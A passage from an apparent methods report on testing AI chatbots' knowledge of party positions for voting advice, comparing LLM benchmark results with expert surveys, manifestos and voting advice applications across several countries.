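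The log-ratio scale also works for single issues if there are categories for both sides. *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs* (Benoit and Laver, 2026) lists 13 categories for the economy but only two for decentralisation. The 2011 set had no immigration scale, which is a drawback for anyone checking party recommendations in Europe.

Coders also make mistakes. Benoit and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment by Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit in which trained coders applied the scheme to the same texts. Reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the coders in the example put a fifth of each side's statements on the wrong side, they would count 270 left-wing statements and 180 right-wing ones, and RILE would be −9 instead of −15. Such random errors pull every party towards the centre, as padding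 does. This may partly explain why manifestos place parties closer to the centre than experts do.

Mistaking one left-wing category for another doesn't change RILE, but it does change the percentages for those categories, and the next test uses the percentages directly.

### Which party cares most, and how much

In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on ten of the project's categories. They chose the four largest and best-known parties from Japan's 2021 election and from South Korea's 2020 election. The models answered in English from memory, without searching the web.

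Attia and Chudziak asked each model 100 questions. In 80 of them, they named one party and asked how much it emphasised an issue. The model could call the issue a core priority, a moderate focus, a minor mention or not really addressed, or say that it didn't know. In the other 20, they named all four of a country's parties and asked which emphasised the issue most and which least. To mark the single-party answers, they sorted the manifesto percentages into four bands, with cut-offs at 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

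| Task | Models correct | Best fixed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Name the party with the most emphasis | 58.1% | 22.2% |
| Name the party with the least emphasis | 48.3% | 27.8% |
| Put one party in the right band | 22.4% | 37.9% |
| Put one party in the right band or the next one | 58.8% | 80.7% |

The last column shows the best score possible from giving the same reply every time. On questions about a single party, answering "not really addressed" every time would beat all seven models, and it requires no knowledge of the parties. The models did far better at comparing parties. On the six issues where the parties really differed, they named the party that emphasised the issue most 69.6 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for a random pick. Their results for naming the party that emphasised it least are less impressive than they look in the table, because ties would let a random pick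 succeed 35 per cent of the time.

Refusals don't explain the poor placements. Claude Sonnet refused to answer more than half of the questions about single parties, but most models rarely refused. Counting only the questions the models answered raises their accuracy to about 26 per cent, which is still below the accuracy of the fixed answer.

Attia and Chudziak think the models don't know how much of a manifesto is devoted to an issue such as welfare. People often write that one party cares more about welfare than another, but hardly anybody writes that welfare takes up 7 per cent of a manifesto, so a model could learn the order of the parties without learning the amounts. To check that the models could use the scale, they put the correct band for all four parties into the prompt, and accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent.

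That result is weaker than it looks, as they partly accept, because the models only had to copy the answer. A more ordinary explanation for the original failure is that the questions apparently offered the four labels without the percentages behind them. With 56 categories, the average category takes up under 2 per cent of a manifesto. A human analyst could reasonably call a category with 4 per cent moderate, since that is more than twice the average, but it is "minor" in the answer key.

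The errors are what one would expect if the models knew the parties but used "core priority" more generously than the answer key does. The models described issues as moderate or core priorities 72.2 per cent of the time, while the answer key had them in those categories only 33.7 per cent of the time. The models' ordering of the parties was still about right. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the models' own placements, the top or bottom party was correct in 52.8 per cent of the 36 usable cases, close to the 60.0 per cent that the models achieved on those cases when asked to compare the parties directly. Attia and Chudziak suggest a scale with seven or eleven points. Printing the cut-offs in the question would be a better test, because it would remove the ambiguity about what the labels mean.

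### What the manifesto key can't show

The proximity rule uses a party's position on an issue, but Attia and Chudziak's answer key measures only how much the issue matters to the party. Two parties that each devote 8 per cent of their manifestos to expanding welfare may want to expand it by very different amounts. A model could therefore fail the test and still know every position needed to advise a voter.

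Salience can still break ties between parties, which may be how the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) won so many recommendations.

The answer key is also old, so if the questions didn't specify the election, a model could lose marks for correctly describing a party's latest programme. The "Economic Goals" category also has a misleading name. Coders use it only for general statements that fit nowhere else, so a party with a detailed economic programme scores low because its main promises go into other categories. The models confidently called it a core priority for such parties. Attia and Chudziak noticed this and left the category out of their main results.

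Leaving out smaller parties is a bigger limitation for assessing voting advice. In a pilot, Attia and Chudziak found that the models' knowledge of minor parties was limited and unreliable however they asked, so they tested only large ones. That is sensible for studying the difference between ordering and placing, but the main results can't show whether a model that recommends the JCP knows that the Social Democratic Party gave almost all the same answers.

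For anyone testing chatbots, the most useful finding may be that results depend on how the verdict is extracted. The researchers asked each model to finish with a labelled line stating its verdict. When they instead extracted the verdict from ordinary prose, by looking for a phrase such as "the most" and taking the nearest party name, a quarter of the responses appeared to name the same party as both highest and lowest. Even when the prompt contained the answer, this method recovered the right party only 72.3 per cent of the time, against 95.6 per cent with the labelled line. Someone who uses a crude program to read chatbots' recommendations could easily mistake the program's errors for the chatbots' errors.

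If models also know the order of parties' positions better than the positions themselves, their advice would be more reliable for voters at the edges than for those in between, where most close calls arise. Suppose Parties A, B and C stand in that order from left to right, and a voter is at 7. If B is at 5 and C at 8, the voter's best match is C. If B is at 6.5 and C at 10, it is B. The order is the same in both cases, so knowing the order isn't enough to identify the best match. It would be enough for a voter to the left of all three parties, who is closest to A wherever the others stand.

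### Germany: predicting the parties' answers

In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether models know parties' positions. They collected 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements, 38 from each of ten state elections and the 2021 federal election, along with the parties' official answers. They asked six models whether a named party had answered "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" to each statement. A model scored a point only if it gave the party's exact answer.

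The models did poorly, especially on the two big centrist parties, the SPD and the CDU/CSU. GPT-4o was the most accurate and Cohere's Command the least. Batzner and colleagues ran the test in January 2025 on models that were already ageing, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-3.5, so current models probably do better overall.

The weakness on centre parties may last longer because their positions are harder to guess from the party's name. A model can get many of the AfD's answers right by picking the right-wing side every time, without knowing anything about the proposal, so high accuracy on the AfD may show only that the model knows the party's reputation. Accuracy on the SPD or the CDU/CSU requires more detailed knowledge, because these parties side with the left on some statements and with the right on others.

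Misplacing the centre parties is also the most serious mistake for an adviser, because these parties have neighbours on both sides. Placing the CDU/CSU too far left might explain Gemini's surplus of AfD recommendations, although Batzner and colleagues did not test a Gemini model.

The test was harsh in some ways. Of the 418 statements, 380 came from state elections, on matters such as evening shopping hours in Bavaria. The question included the party and the statement but apparently not the year or the election, and a party's branches in different states can disagree. When a party's position was "agree", exact scoring also counted "neutral" as just as wrong as "disagree", though that smaller error would often not change which party matched a voter best.

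In a different test, Batzner and colleagues asked the models for their own answers to the statements. The next table shows how closely two models' answers matched those of four parties, first under Wahl-O-Mat's rule, which gives half a point when only one side is neutral, and then counting only identical answers.

| | Greens | SPD | CDU/CSU | AfD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Wahl-O-Mat rule | 75.8% | 71.4% | 49.8% | 34.6% |
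| GPT-4o, identical answers only | 60.9% | 56.9% | 32.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, Wahl-O-Mat rule | 63.4% | 60.5% | 53.6% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, identical answers only | 27.0% | 22.5% | 14.8% | 5.5% |

A model that answered "neutral" to everything would score at least 50 per cent with every party under the Wahl-O-Mat rule. Claude 3 Sonnet came close to doing that. Its score of 53.6 per cent with the CDU/CSU drops by 38.8 points when half points don't count, so exactly one side was neutral in about 78 per cent of the comparisons. Most of that score therefore reflects the model's neutral answers. GPT-4o did take sides, usually with the left and the Greens, but this doesn't show whether it can predict any party's positions, because a person can disagree with the AfD on almost everything and still predict its answers perfectly.

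Role-play comes closer to testing whether models know where parties stand. Batzner and colleagues put the statements to the models again, this time telling them to answer as a party's leader in parliament. Agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by over 24 per cent when GPT-4o played its leader, but by only about 2 per cent when Claude 3 Sonnet did. When either model played Alice Weidel of the AfD, it still agreed more with the CDU/CSU and the FDP than with the AfD. The first version of the study (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) found the same with GPT-3.5, which agreed with the AfD on 56 per cent and with the CDU/CSU on 64 per cent when playing Weidel.

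These models may have been able to give the AfD's answers but didn't, because companies train their products to avoid extreme statements. Asking a model directly what a party's answer is avoids that problem, so it is the better measure.

### Letting models place the parties

Some political scientists now use language models to estimate where parties stand, because it is fast and cheap. Their results provide a check on what models know about parties in many more countries.

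Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping (A)Ideology*, gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of two European parties and asked which was more right-wing. They did this seven times for every possible pair and kept the commonest answer. To turn the answers into positions, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each party a score θ such that

**Probability that A counts as further right than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))**

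When two parties with equal scores are compared, each has a 50 per cent chance of being placed further right. If one party's score is 2 points higher, its chance rises to 88 per cent. The procedure finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons.

The resulting scale was closest to the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), with a correlation of 0.78 in 2009. It matched voters' placements somewhat less closely and manifestos least. The way RILE processes coded manifesto statements may partly explain the weaker match, because another method applied to the same statements correlated with GPT-3.5's scale almost as well as the experts' placements did. Larger models, including GPT-4o, did better than GPT-3.5.

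Di Leo and colleagues think that GPT-3.5 captures a party's reputation more than its policies. The model was no better than existing measures at tracking how parties' positions changed between elections. Reputation is enough to tell a communist party from a conservative one, but it is a poor guide to a party that has recently changed its policies. Voters may be asking a chatbot because they want to know about that change.

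Models place parties much more accurately when they are given the manifesto. Benoit and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Each model summarised what a manifesto proposed on one issue in 300 to 400 words, and then all three scored every summary from 1 to 7. The average scores generally correlated with expert surveys at 0.87 to 0.92. That is about as high as anyone could expect, because two random halves of an expert panel correlated with each other at only about 0.90.

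Decentralisation was the exception. Experts saw a wide range of party positions, but nearly every manifesto favoured some decentralisation. Manifestos also took greener positions than experts attributed to the parties. A chatbot that relied only on manifestos would therefore tend to make parties look more alike on such issues than they are.

Giving a model the text isn't enough if it has to find one paragraph in 150 pages. Benoit and colleagues got substantially worse results when they skipped the summaries. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2023) likewise found that scoring a whole manifesto at once was worse than scoring it sentence by sentence, at least for telling apart manifestos from the same party. Developers who add manifestos to a voting chatbot should probably have it extract the relevant passages before it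 compares parties.

High correlations can also hide the errors that matter most for voting advice. If a model placed every party two points too far left, its correlation with the experts would still be 1, because correlation ignores a uniform shift. But the shift would match more voters with the party furthest right, as the invented example for Germany showed with a shift of only 0.6 points. Benoit and colleagues guard against this by also comparing the spread of the scores, and they find a close match with the experts on the economy, social policy, immigration and the EU. However, most users' chatbots don't follow this procedure when they answer.

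Compressing the scale would also distort recommendations. Caliskan (2024) compared RILE scores from language models with those from human coders. According to Attia and Chudziak's summary of the published version, the models made the ideological extremes recorded by the human coders less extreme. If a far-right party stands at 10 and its neighbour at 8, voters above 9 are closest to the far-right party. A model that moves that party to 9 but leaves its neighbour at 8 lowers the boundary to 8.5, so making a party look more moderate can get it recommended to more voters.

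Salience, or how much an issue matters to a party, is harder for models to estimate than position, even when they are given the manifesto. Benoit and Laver had Gemini 2.5 Pro score the salience of six issues in 246 manifestos. In their best version, the six scores had to add up to 1, and their average correlation with expert ratings was 0.48. It rose to 0.63 when the expert ratings were rescaled in the same way. The higher figure should be treated with caution because the manuscript reports exactly the same six correlations for the human-coded data, which looks like a copying error in one of the tables.

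Benoit and Laver got their worst results, an average correlation of 0.27, when they asked models which of two issues mattered more to a party. Many of the issues were nearly tied, and a forced choice treats a tiny difference the same as a large one. This result seems to contradict Attia and Chudziak, who found that models were much better at comparing, but they asked models to compare parties on one issue, which is also how journalists usually write about parties.

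A model's accuracy may also depend on where it learned about politics. *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data* (Gessler and Hutter, 2026) compared newspaper coverage of 111 election campaigns with coded manifestos. Parties' positions were largely similar in the two sources, but salience, or how much parties emphasised each issue, differed significantly, especially for niche parties. A model that had learned about politics mainly from the news would thus do worse when tested against manifestos on what parties emphasise than on where they stand.

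### Why one model can't vouch for another

If models track experts this closely, a checker might be tempted to have one model place the parties and use its placements to judge another model's recommendations. The trouble is that both may have learned the same mistakes. Each model's placement of a party can be written as

**Placement = true position + shared error + the model's own error**

When a checker subtracts one model's placement of a party from another's, the party's true position and any error the models share cancel out. If both models place the CDU/CSU one point too far left, the difference is zero and the checker can't detect the error.

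Averaging more models reduces only the errors they don't share. Suppose shared and unshared errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A single model's placement then has a typical error of 0.71. Averaging 18 models reduces it to 0.51, and no number of models can bring it below 0.5. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) describes a panel of models that scored 41 manifestos from the 2024 European election, and asks whether disagreement among the models points to unreliable scores. Disagreement may well do so, but agreement can't show that a score is right, because the models may share the same error.

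Expert surveys can lead different models to make the same errors. Researchers have published Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES) scores for decades, and other authors repeat them in articles, books and teaching material. A model trained on that writing may reproduce the experts' judgements, including the wrong ones. Its agreement with CHES would then partly reflect copying, and it would not be an independent check on another model trained on the same writing.

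The evidence that models copy the scores is weak. Di Leo and colleagues searched ten years of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use to train models, and concluded that the raw survey data was either missing or in a format that models couldn't process. Benoit and colleagues removed party names from their summaries and had GPT-4o score them again. The new scores correlated at 0.99 with the old ones, so the model was evidently working from the text. Benoit and colleagues also cite models' statements that they don't recall CHES scores, but these are weak evidence because a model can't look up what was in its training data.

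These checks make copying from the dataset unlikely, but they don't show that the models are independent of the experts. Removing party names helps prevent copying when a model places a party from its manifesto, but it can't help when a chatbot answers from memory, because the name is all the chatbot has to go on. A model could also have absorbed the experts' opinions without seeing the CHES spreadsheet, since many of them write about these parties for a living. Di Leo and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5 and the experts may have similar biases.

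In *Can ChatGPT accurately identify the position of parties?*, Bol and Bono (2025) asked ChatGPT and a group of French experts to place the same parties at the same time, during the 2024 European election campaign, so the model couldn't have learned those experts' answers. It could still have learned earlier expert scores, which predict new ones well because most parties move slowly. A close match between ChatGPT and the experts would therefore be most informative for a new party or one that had just changed its position.

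Benoit and Laver advise researchers not to have models answer questions about parties from memory, because nobody can trace such an answer to a source or prove it wrong. That is good advice for research, but if voters' chatbots answer from memory, a checker has to test them that way, using an answer key the models can't have seen. VAA makers produce one before every election. They could put the new statements to the models, without web access, after the parties have replied but before anyone publishes the replies, and score the models' answers separately for each party. The most useful statements would be those on which a party's answer had changed since the last election, because a model that answered only from the party's reputation would get them wrong.

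## Twelve European countries: three measures of party positions compared

The tests in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan each relied mainly on one kind of source for party positions. A different source might have changed which answers the researchers marked as wrong. How often this would happen depends on how much the sources differ. Gatti measured this for 60 parties in 12 Western European countries, using data from the 2014 European Parliament election.

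### How far parties stand from their voters

Gatti did not compare the party positions directly. For each party and issue, he calculated how far the party stood from the people who supported it:

**Gap = average of (party's position − voter's position) over the party's voters**

All positions run from 0 to 1, and higher numbers are more right-wing. If a party is at 0.7 on immigration and its voters average 0.6, the gap is 0.1, so the party is slightly to the right of its voters. A negative gap means the party is to their left.

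Gatti calculated each gap in three ways. The first two used voter data from the European Election Study (EES), a survey conducted in every member state just after the election. The first combined this data with party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), and the second with positions from the Euromanifesto project, which codes the programmes that parties write for European elections. The third used data on both voters and parties from euandi, the Europe-wide voting advice application (VAA), in which voters and parties respond to the same statements.

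If the sources agreed, a party that was well to the left of its voters in one calculation would also be to their left in the others. The table shows how strongly the gaps between parties and their voters correlate across sources, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

| Issue | Experts and VAA | Experts and manifestos | Manifestos and VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redistribution | 0.56 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
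| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| EU integration | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Gender issues | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Environment | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| All five together | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.26 |

The three sources agree fairly well on the EU and poorly on the environment. On redistribution, the experts and the VAA agree moderately, but the manifestos match neither. The figures are rough because there are only about 60 parties. The 95 per cent range is about 0.35 to 0.71 for the 0.56 and about −0.35 to 0.15 for the −0.11. The manifestos therefore seem unrelated to the experts' picture of redistribution, rather than opposed to it.

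The middle column probably overstates how well experts and manifestos agree, because both calculations subtract the same voters' answers. If the EES interviewed unusually left-wing supporters of a party, the error would appear in both gaps and make them look more alike. The expert and VAA gaps are calculated from different voters' answers, yet they agree most closely.

Gatti attributes the agreement to both measures relying on the judgement of political scientists, though euandi also uses the parties' own answers. That is plausible, but it makes the agreement less reassuring for anyone checking a chatbot, because two groups of political scientists may share a mistaken view of a party.

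### Why the sources disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how the questions were worded, which Gatti's appendix shows side by side. On redistribution, the experts judged whether a party favoured redistributing wealth from the rich to the poor, while the euandi statement was that social programmes should be maintained even at the cost of higher taxes. A conservative party that defends pensions but opposes taking more from the rich would be on the right on the first question and on the left on the second, and both placements would be correct.

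The comparison on the environment has the same problem. The experts weighed environmental protection against economic growth, whereas euandi asked about supporting renewable energy even if it raised energy costs. A party can support renewable energy and still put growth first. This may be why even the experts and the VAA agree so little on the issue.

The manifesto measure is based on counts of statements rather than on a question. Its log-ratio scale, described earlier, works well only if parties write on both sides of an issue. Many parties write for or against European integration, but few are likely to campaign openly for welfare cuts. Suppose one party makes 20 statements in favour of welfare, another makes five, and neither makes any against. Their scores are log(0.5/20.5) = −3.7 and log(0.5/5.5) = −2.4, so the first party appears much further left only because it wrote more. This would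 explain why the manifesto measure does well on the EU and fails on redistribution, though Gatti doesn't test this explanation.

If a measure of party position depends on the amount of text, it partly measures salience, and sources agree less on salience than on positions. Gessler and Hutter's comparison of newspapers with manifestos pointed to this lower agreement on salience. Helbling and Tresch found much the same in *Measuring party positions and issue salience from media coverage*, which also compared surveys of voters and experts.

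The manifesto result for gender issues needs a separate check because Gatti's appendix lists the same three codes for statements on traditional morality as both left-wing and right-wing. This may be only a typing error in the table. If the calculation also used the codes that way, each of these statements counted for both sides and pulled the party towards the middle, which could help explain the correlation of 0.01 with the VAA.

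Gatti also tested whether some kinds of party produced more disagreement than others. Three did:

| Kind of party | Where the disagreement was larger |
|---|---|
| Parties with short manifestos | Between manifestos and VAA |
| Parties on which experts disagreed | Between experts and VAA |
| Parties new to euandi | Between manifestos and VAA |

Coding mistakes matter more in short manifestos. One mistake affects a fifth of a programme's statements on the environment if there are five, but only a fiftieth if there are 50. The statistical evidence for this effect is weaker than for the other two.

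Adding experts wouldn't necessarily solve the second problem. Ecker and colleagues found that disagreement among the experts mattered more than their number. A larger panel can't settle what the scale means or which wing of a party to believe.

The manifestos and the VAA disagreed more about new parties than about the others, but the experts and the VAA did not. "New" means that euandi had not covered the party in 2009, so some of these parties may have existed for years. This is the result that matters most for chatbots, because voters are likely to need advice about parties they don't know. For a party like the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW) in Germany, a coded manifesto would probably be the least reliable check.

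Together with party size and government status, these characteristics accounted for only 14 per cent of the variation between manifestos and VAA and 20 per cent between experts and VAA. No characteristic that Gatti tried predicted where experts and manifestos would disagree.

Timing accounts for some of the remaining differences between the measures. Parties and voters used euandi during the campaign, but the CHES experts answered well after the election and rated each party for the whole of 2014. If a party changed course in the autumn, euandi and CHES could place it differently and both be correct.

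The voters seem to matter less. When Gatti reweighted euandi's users, who aren't typical of the electorate, to match the EES by age, gender and education, the correlations barely changed. This test is hard to check because the appendix gives identical figures for the two groups on all three, which looks like a copying error. The weights also didn't correct for interest in politics. But Gatti got similar results with voters from a different survey, the European Social Survey, so the main cause is probably the party positions.

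Voters and experts may also use the same scale differently, as noted for Germany. According to Gatti, voters tend to place themselves and their favourite party near the centre, since moderation sounds reasonable, and parties they dislike towards the ends. Experts are more willing to use the whole scale. A voter whose views are at 9 may answer 7, and a proximity rule will then recommend a more moderate party than it should.

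Political scientists can correct for this if they know where each voter places the parties. The usual method treats a voter's answers as

**Reported position = shift + stretch × true position**

A voter who puts every party one point too far right has a shift of 1, and a voter who bunches the parties in the middle has a stretch below 1. After estimating both numbers, researchers can convert the voter's own answer to the common scale. But surveys seldom ask voters to place parties on single issues, so few researchers make this conversion, and nobody asks a chatbot's users to place the parties.

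### Closer agreement on the positions themselves

Sources agree much better when researchers compare the party positions directly. In *Three sides of the same coin?*, Ferreira da Silva, Reiljan and colleagues (2023) compared euandi's positions for 411 parties in 28 countries with CHES and with the Manifesto Project's coding of national election programmes. They covered the European elections of 2009, 2014 and 2019 and grouped the issues into three broad dimensions.

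| Dimension | Experts and VAA | Experts and manifestos | Manifestos and VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic left–right | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Cultural liberal–conservative | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| For or against EU integration | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Manifestos again agree least with the other two measures, and the agreement is again weakest on economics. When Ferreira da Silva and colleagues used the 2014 Euromanifestos, as Gatti did, the correlation on economic left and right fell to 0.37 with the VAA and 0.38 with the experts. On the EU, it rose to 0.68 and 0.77. Parties naturally write more about Europe than about taxes in their programmes for a European election.

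They also checked how ordinary voters placed the parties. On the left-right scale, the voters' placements correlated at 0.74 with the experts', 0.65 with the VAA's and 0.39 with those from the manifestos. This is some evidence for the experts' placements, although voters and experts may both have learned a party's reputation from the same newspapers.

Bad timing can lower the correlation between the voter data and the experts' placements. The 2014 survey left out the question about parties' positions on Europe, and the organisers only asked it the following March. The correlation for 2014 was 0.57, against 0.74 in 2009 and 0.79 in 2019. The timing gap was larger for some of the Manifesto Project's documents. For Portugal, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues had to match the VAA's 2009 positions with programmes from 2005.

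The two studies disagree about whether involving the parties improves the placements. euandi invites each party to place itself, and in 2014 slightly over half did. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues found that the VAA's placements were closer to the experts' for parties that took part, and counted this in favour of the method. Gatti found no such effect. The effect in the earlier study also shrank by about a third and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used all the available statements instead of the 15 that appeared in every election.

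### Why both results can be true

The correlation between the same experts and the same VAA is 0.75 in one study and 0.53 in the other. Most of the difference probably comes from what the two studies compared.

Parties are spread widely across the political spectrum, but each usually stands fairly near its own voters. An error that is small compared with the distance between a communist and a nationalist party can therefore be as large as the gap between a party and its voters. If experts place a party at 8, the VAA places it at 7, and its voters average 7, the two party scores are close, but only the experts' score puts the party to the right of its voters.

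The effect on a correlation is easy to calculate if the errors in the two sources are independent and equally large. Variance is a measure of how spread out a set of numbers is, and

**Correlation = variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors)**

Suppose the parties' true positions have a variance of 9 and each source adds errors with a variance of 3. Positions from two sources then correlate at 9/12, or 0.75. If the true gaps between parties and their voters have a variance of 3, the gaps correlate at 3/6, or 0.50. The party positions are equally accurate in both cases. These numbers are invented but close to what the two studies found.

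Gatti also compared single issues, while Ferreira da Silva and colleagues averaged several statements. Averaging cancels out some errors and reduces the effect of any one oddly worded statement. On the cultural dimension in 2014, the correlation between the expert and VAA measures rose from 0.68 to 0.86 when the average included every available statement instead of only the eight repeated in all three elections.

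Broad positions may also be fairly robust to the choice of statements. *Assessing the applicability of vote advice applications for estimating party positions* describes a test with Germany's 2017 Wahl-O-Mat in which researchers reweighted the statements using outside sources, and the parties' estimated positions hardly changed. This result is more useful for mapping the party system than for advising a voter who asks about three particular issues, since that voter's match depends on the parties' positions on those three.

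Gatti's results are therefore the more relevant warning about individual issues for anyone checking a chatbot that was given only a few issue positions. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues show better how well the sources agree on the parties themselves.

### What a correlation can't tell a voter

Neither study shows how many voters would get a different best party if a checker changed the source. The correlations of 0.53 and 0.75 are not the shares of voters whose best party would stay the same.

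There can be a lot of switching even when the correlation is very high. In this invented example, voters are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and each chooses the nearest of four parties.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Party A | 2 | 2 |
| Party B | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Party C | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Party D | 9 | 9 |

The two sets of positions correlate at 0.99, but they put B and C in opposite orders, so every voter between 3.4 and 7.1 who matches B in one source matches C in the other, and vice versa. These voters make up 37 per cent of the total.

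Two sources can also disagree about the gaps between parties and their voters without changing any voter's match. Suppose there are only two parties, whose voters average 2.5 and 7.5. One source puts the parties at 2 and 8, and another puts them at 3 and 7. Both parties are more extreme than their voters in the first source and more moderate in the second, so the gaps that Gatti measured would correlate at −1. The boundary between the parties is at 5 in both sources, so every voter keeps the same match.

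A recommendation depends on how a source places neighbouring parties in one country relative to the voters near the boundary between them. A correlation across Europe mixes these placements with much easier distinctions, such as the one between Greens and nationalists. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also standardised the positions, which removes any overall shift between sources, even though such a shift can change many voters' matches.

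The only way to find out how many voters would switch is to run the same matching rule for the same voters with each set of positions and count the switches.

### A hundred voters and two yardsticks

When measures disagree like this, a serious charge of bias can become a minor one. Suppose 100 voters tell a chatbot their views on immigration, on a scale from 0 to 10. Party R is on the far right and Party M is on the centre-right. Party R scores 10 in both an expert survey and a VAA, while Party M scores 8.4 in the survey and 7.6 in the VAA.

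| Voter's answer | Number of voters | Best match by experts | Best match by VAA | Voters told to choose R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | R | R | 20 |
| 9 | 8 | M | R | 8 |
| 8 | 12 | M | M | 2 |
| 0 to 7 | 60 | M or a party to its left | M or a party to its left | 0 |
| **Total for R** | | **20** | **28** | **30** |

The chatbot recommends Party R to ten too many voters when matches are based on the experts' positions, but to only two too many when they are based on the VAA's. The chatbot's recommendations are the same in both cases, and so is Party R's position. The counts differ because the two sources place the neighbouring party 0.8 points apart, which changes the match for all eight people who answered 9.

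A researcher who used only the experts' party positions could report, with correct arithmetic, that the chatbot named the far-right party 50% more often than it should have. The same correct arithmetic with only the VAA's positions could lead a researcher to report that the chatbot was nearly right.

A second yardstick can also strengthen the charge. If the VAA had matched only 15 voters with Party R, the excess would have been 15. Researchers should choose the yardsticks before seeing the results and publish the result under each, so that neither critics nor developers can pick the one that suits them.

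Each measure is also uncertain, and a checker should carry that uncertainty through to the recommendations. Suppose the experts' average for Party M has a standard error of 0.34, the figure used earlier for a panel of 20. The recommendation for voters who answered 9 switches to Party R if Party M's true position is below 8. The best estimate is 8.4, so the chance of that is about 12 per cent. If the checker redraws the experts many times, Party R's share will be 20 in about 88 per cent of the draws and 28 in the rest.

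That is more informative than adding "plus or minus 0.7" to the party's position, because readers can't tell how many recommendations that margin affects. But redrawing the experts doesn't replace a second source. In this example, it usually gives an excess of ten, while the VAA gives two.

The checker should count a recommendation as an error only if it falls outside the defensible set. Either party is defensible for the voters who answered 9, because each is the best match on one of the measures. That leaves two clear errors, both recommendations of Party R to voters who answered 8.

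Even so, all eight close calls went to Party R, and a careful report would mention this. The chatbot may favour Party R, or it may simply place Party M where the VAA does.

A fair summary would be that this chatbot recommended Party R to 30 voters, whereas the experts' positions supported recommending it to 20 and the VAA's to 28. Two of the chatbot's recommendations were wrong by both measures, and it resolved every close call in the same direction. Saying only that the chatbot is biased by ten points would hide that eight of those points come from using the experts' positions instead of the VAA's.

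This matters less when the excess is large. An eight-point change in the benchmark would remove nearly all of the excess that Gemini gave the Alternative for Germany (AfD), but would account for less than a fifth of the wrong answers that favoured two parties in the Dutch test.

The AfD's own position may not be the problem. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues list the party for 2019 among the 5 per cent on which euandi and the experts agreed most closely. But that agreement was on broad dimensions in an earlier election, and the boundary also depends on where a source places the Christian Democrats.

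### When no yardstick supports the answer

A developer can cite political scientists' disagreement about where parties stand to defend a recommendation in a close call, but not one that is wrong under every measure. If a German voter wants higher taxes for better services, more immigration and strong climate policy, the AfD is not the best match according to any reasonable source. The disagreements described here are mostly about distances between parties, and they are far too small to justify recommending the AfD to that voter.

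Critics also fairly worry that, under this standard, a developer could keep adding poor measures until almost any answer was acceptable, because each added measure can enlarge the defensible set but never shrink it. Gatti's manifesto measure of redistribution would be especially effective for this, because it is unrelated to both of the other sources.

The checker therefore needs a reason to use each measure, and the best reason is that it covers the question the voter answered. If voters responded to the euandi statement on social programmes, the parties' positions on that same statement are the best justified measure. If they answered the EES question on redistribution, the CHES positions are, because EES and CHES have used matching questions since 2014. A coded manifesto can still be useful where parties write plenty on both sides of an issue, as many do on Europe.

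Merging the sources into one score doesn't avoid the choice between them. *Measuring the Ideology of Political Parties Worldwide* (Lavallée, Marx and colleagues, 2025) combines information from expert surveys and manifestos for over 4,000 parties in 180 countries. This could make checks possible in places that have never had a VAA. But a combined score alone doesn't show whether its sources agreed on the party in question.

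Counting only the errors that every measure confirms gives a minimum. If the experts in the invented example are right about Party M, the chatbot misled ten people, but the count leaves out eight of them because the VAA made a mistake. A checker can avoid being selective by reporting a range of two to ten rather than either number alone.

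## How the matching rule changes the best party

Researchers who agree on where every party stands can still disagree about which one suits a voter best, because they may use different formulas to turn many agreements and disagreements into one ranking. The common formulas treat large gaps, small gaps and neutral answers differently.

### The main rules

The simplest rule, an agreement count, gives a party one point for each answer identical to the voter's and nothing for a near miss. According to Berdoz and colleagues, StemWijzer works this way. Wahl-O-Mat and euandi use city-block distance, the proximity formula from the first section, which adds up the gaps between answers. Euclidean distance squares each gap and takes the square root of the sum. One gap of 4 then counts as much as sixteen gaps of 1, compared with four under city-block distance.

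Directional scoring rewards a party for being on the voter's side and for taking a strong stand there. Answers run from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with 0 as neutral, and the rule multiplies the voter's answer x by the party's answer z on each issue:

**Directional score = Σᵢ xᵢ × zᵢ**

Under directional scoring, a voter who mildly agrees with a proposal gets a higher score with a party that strongly agrees (1 × 2 = 2) than with one that also mildly agrees (1 × 1 = 1). Hybrid rules, such as the one used by EUVox, a VAA for the 2014 European election, combine directional scoring with proximity scoring, which is based on the distance between the voter's and the party's positions. Wagner and Ruusuvirta found in *Matching voters to parties* that most other VAAs use proximity scoring, with some elements of directional scoring and issue weighting.

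In this invented example, one voter and four parties respond to five statements.

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Statement 3 | Statement 4 | Statement 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Party A | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
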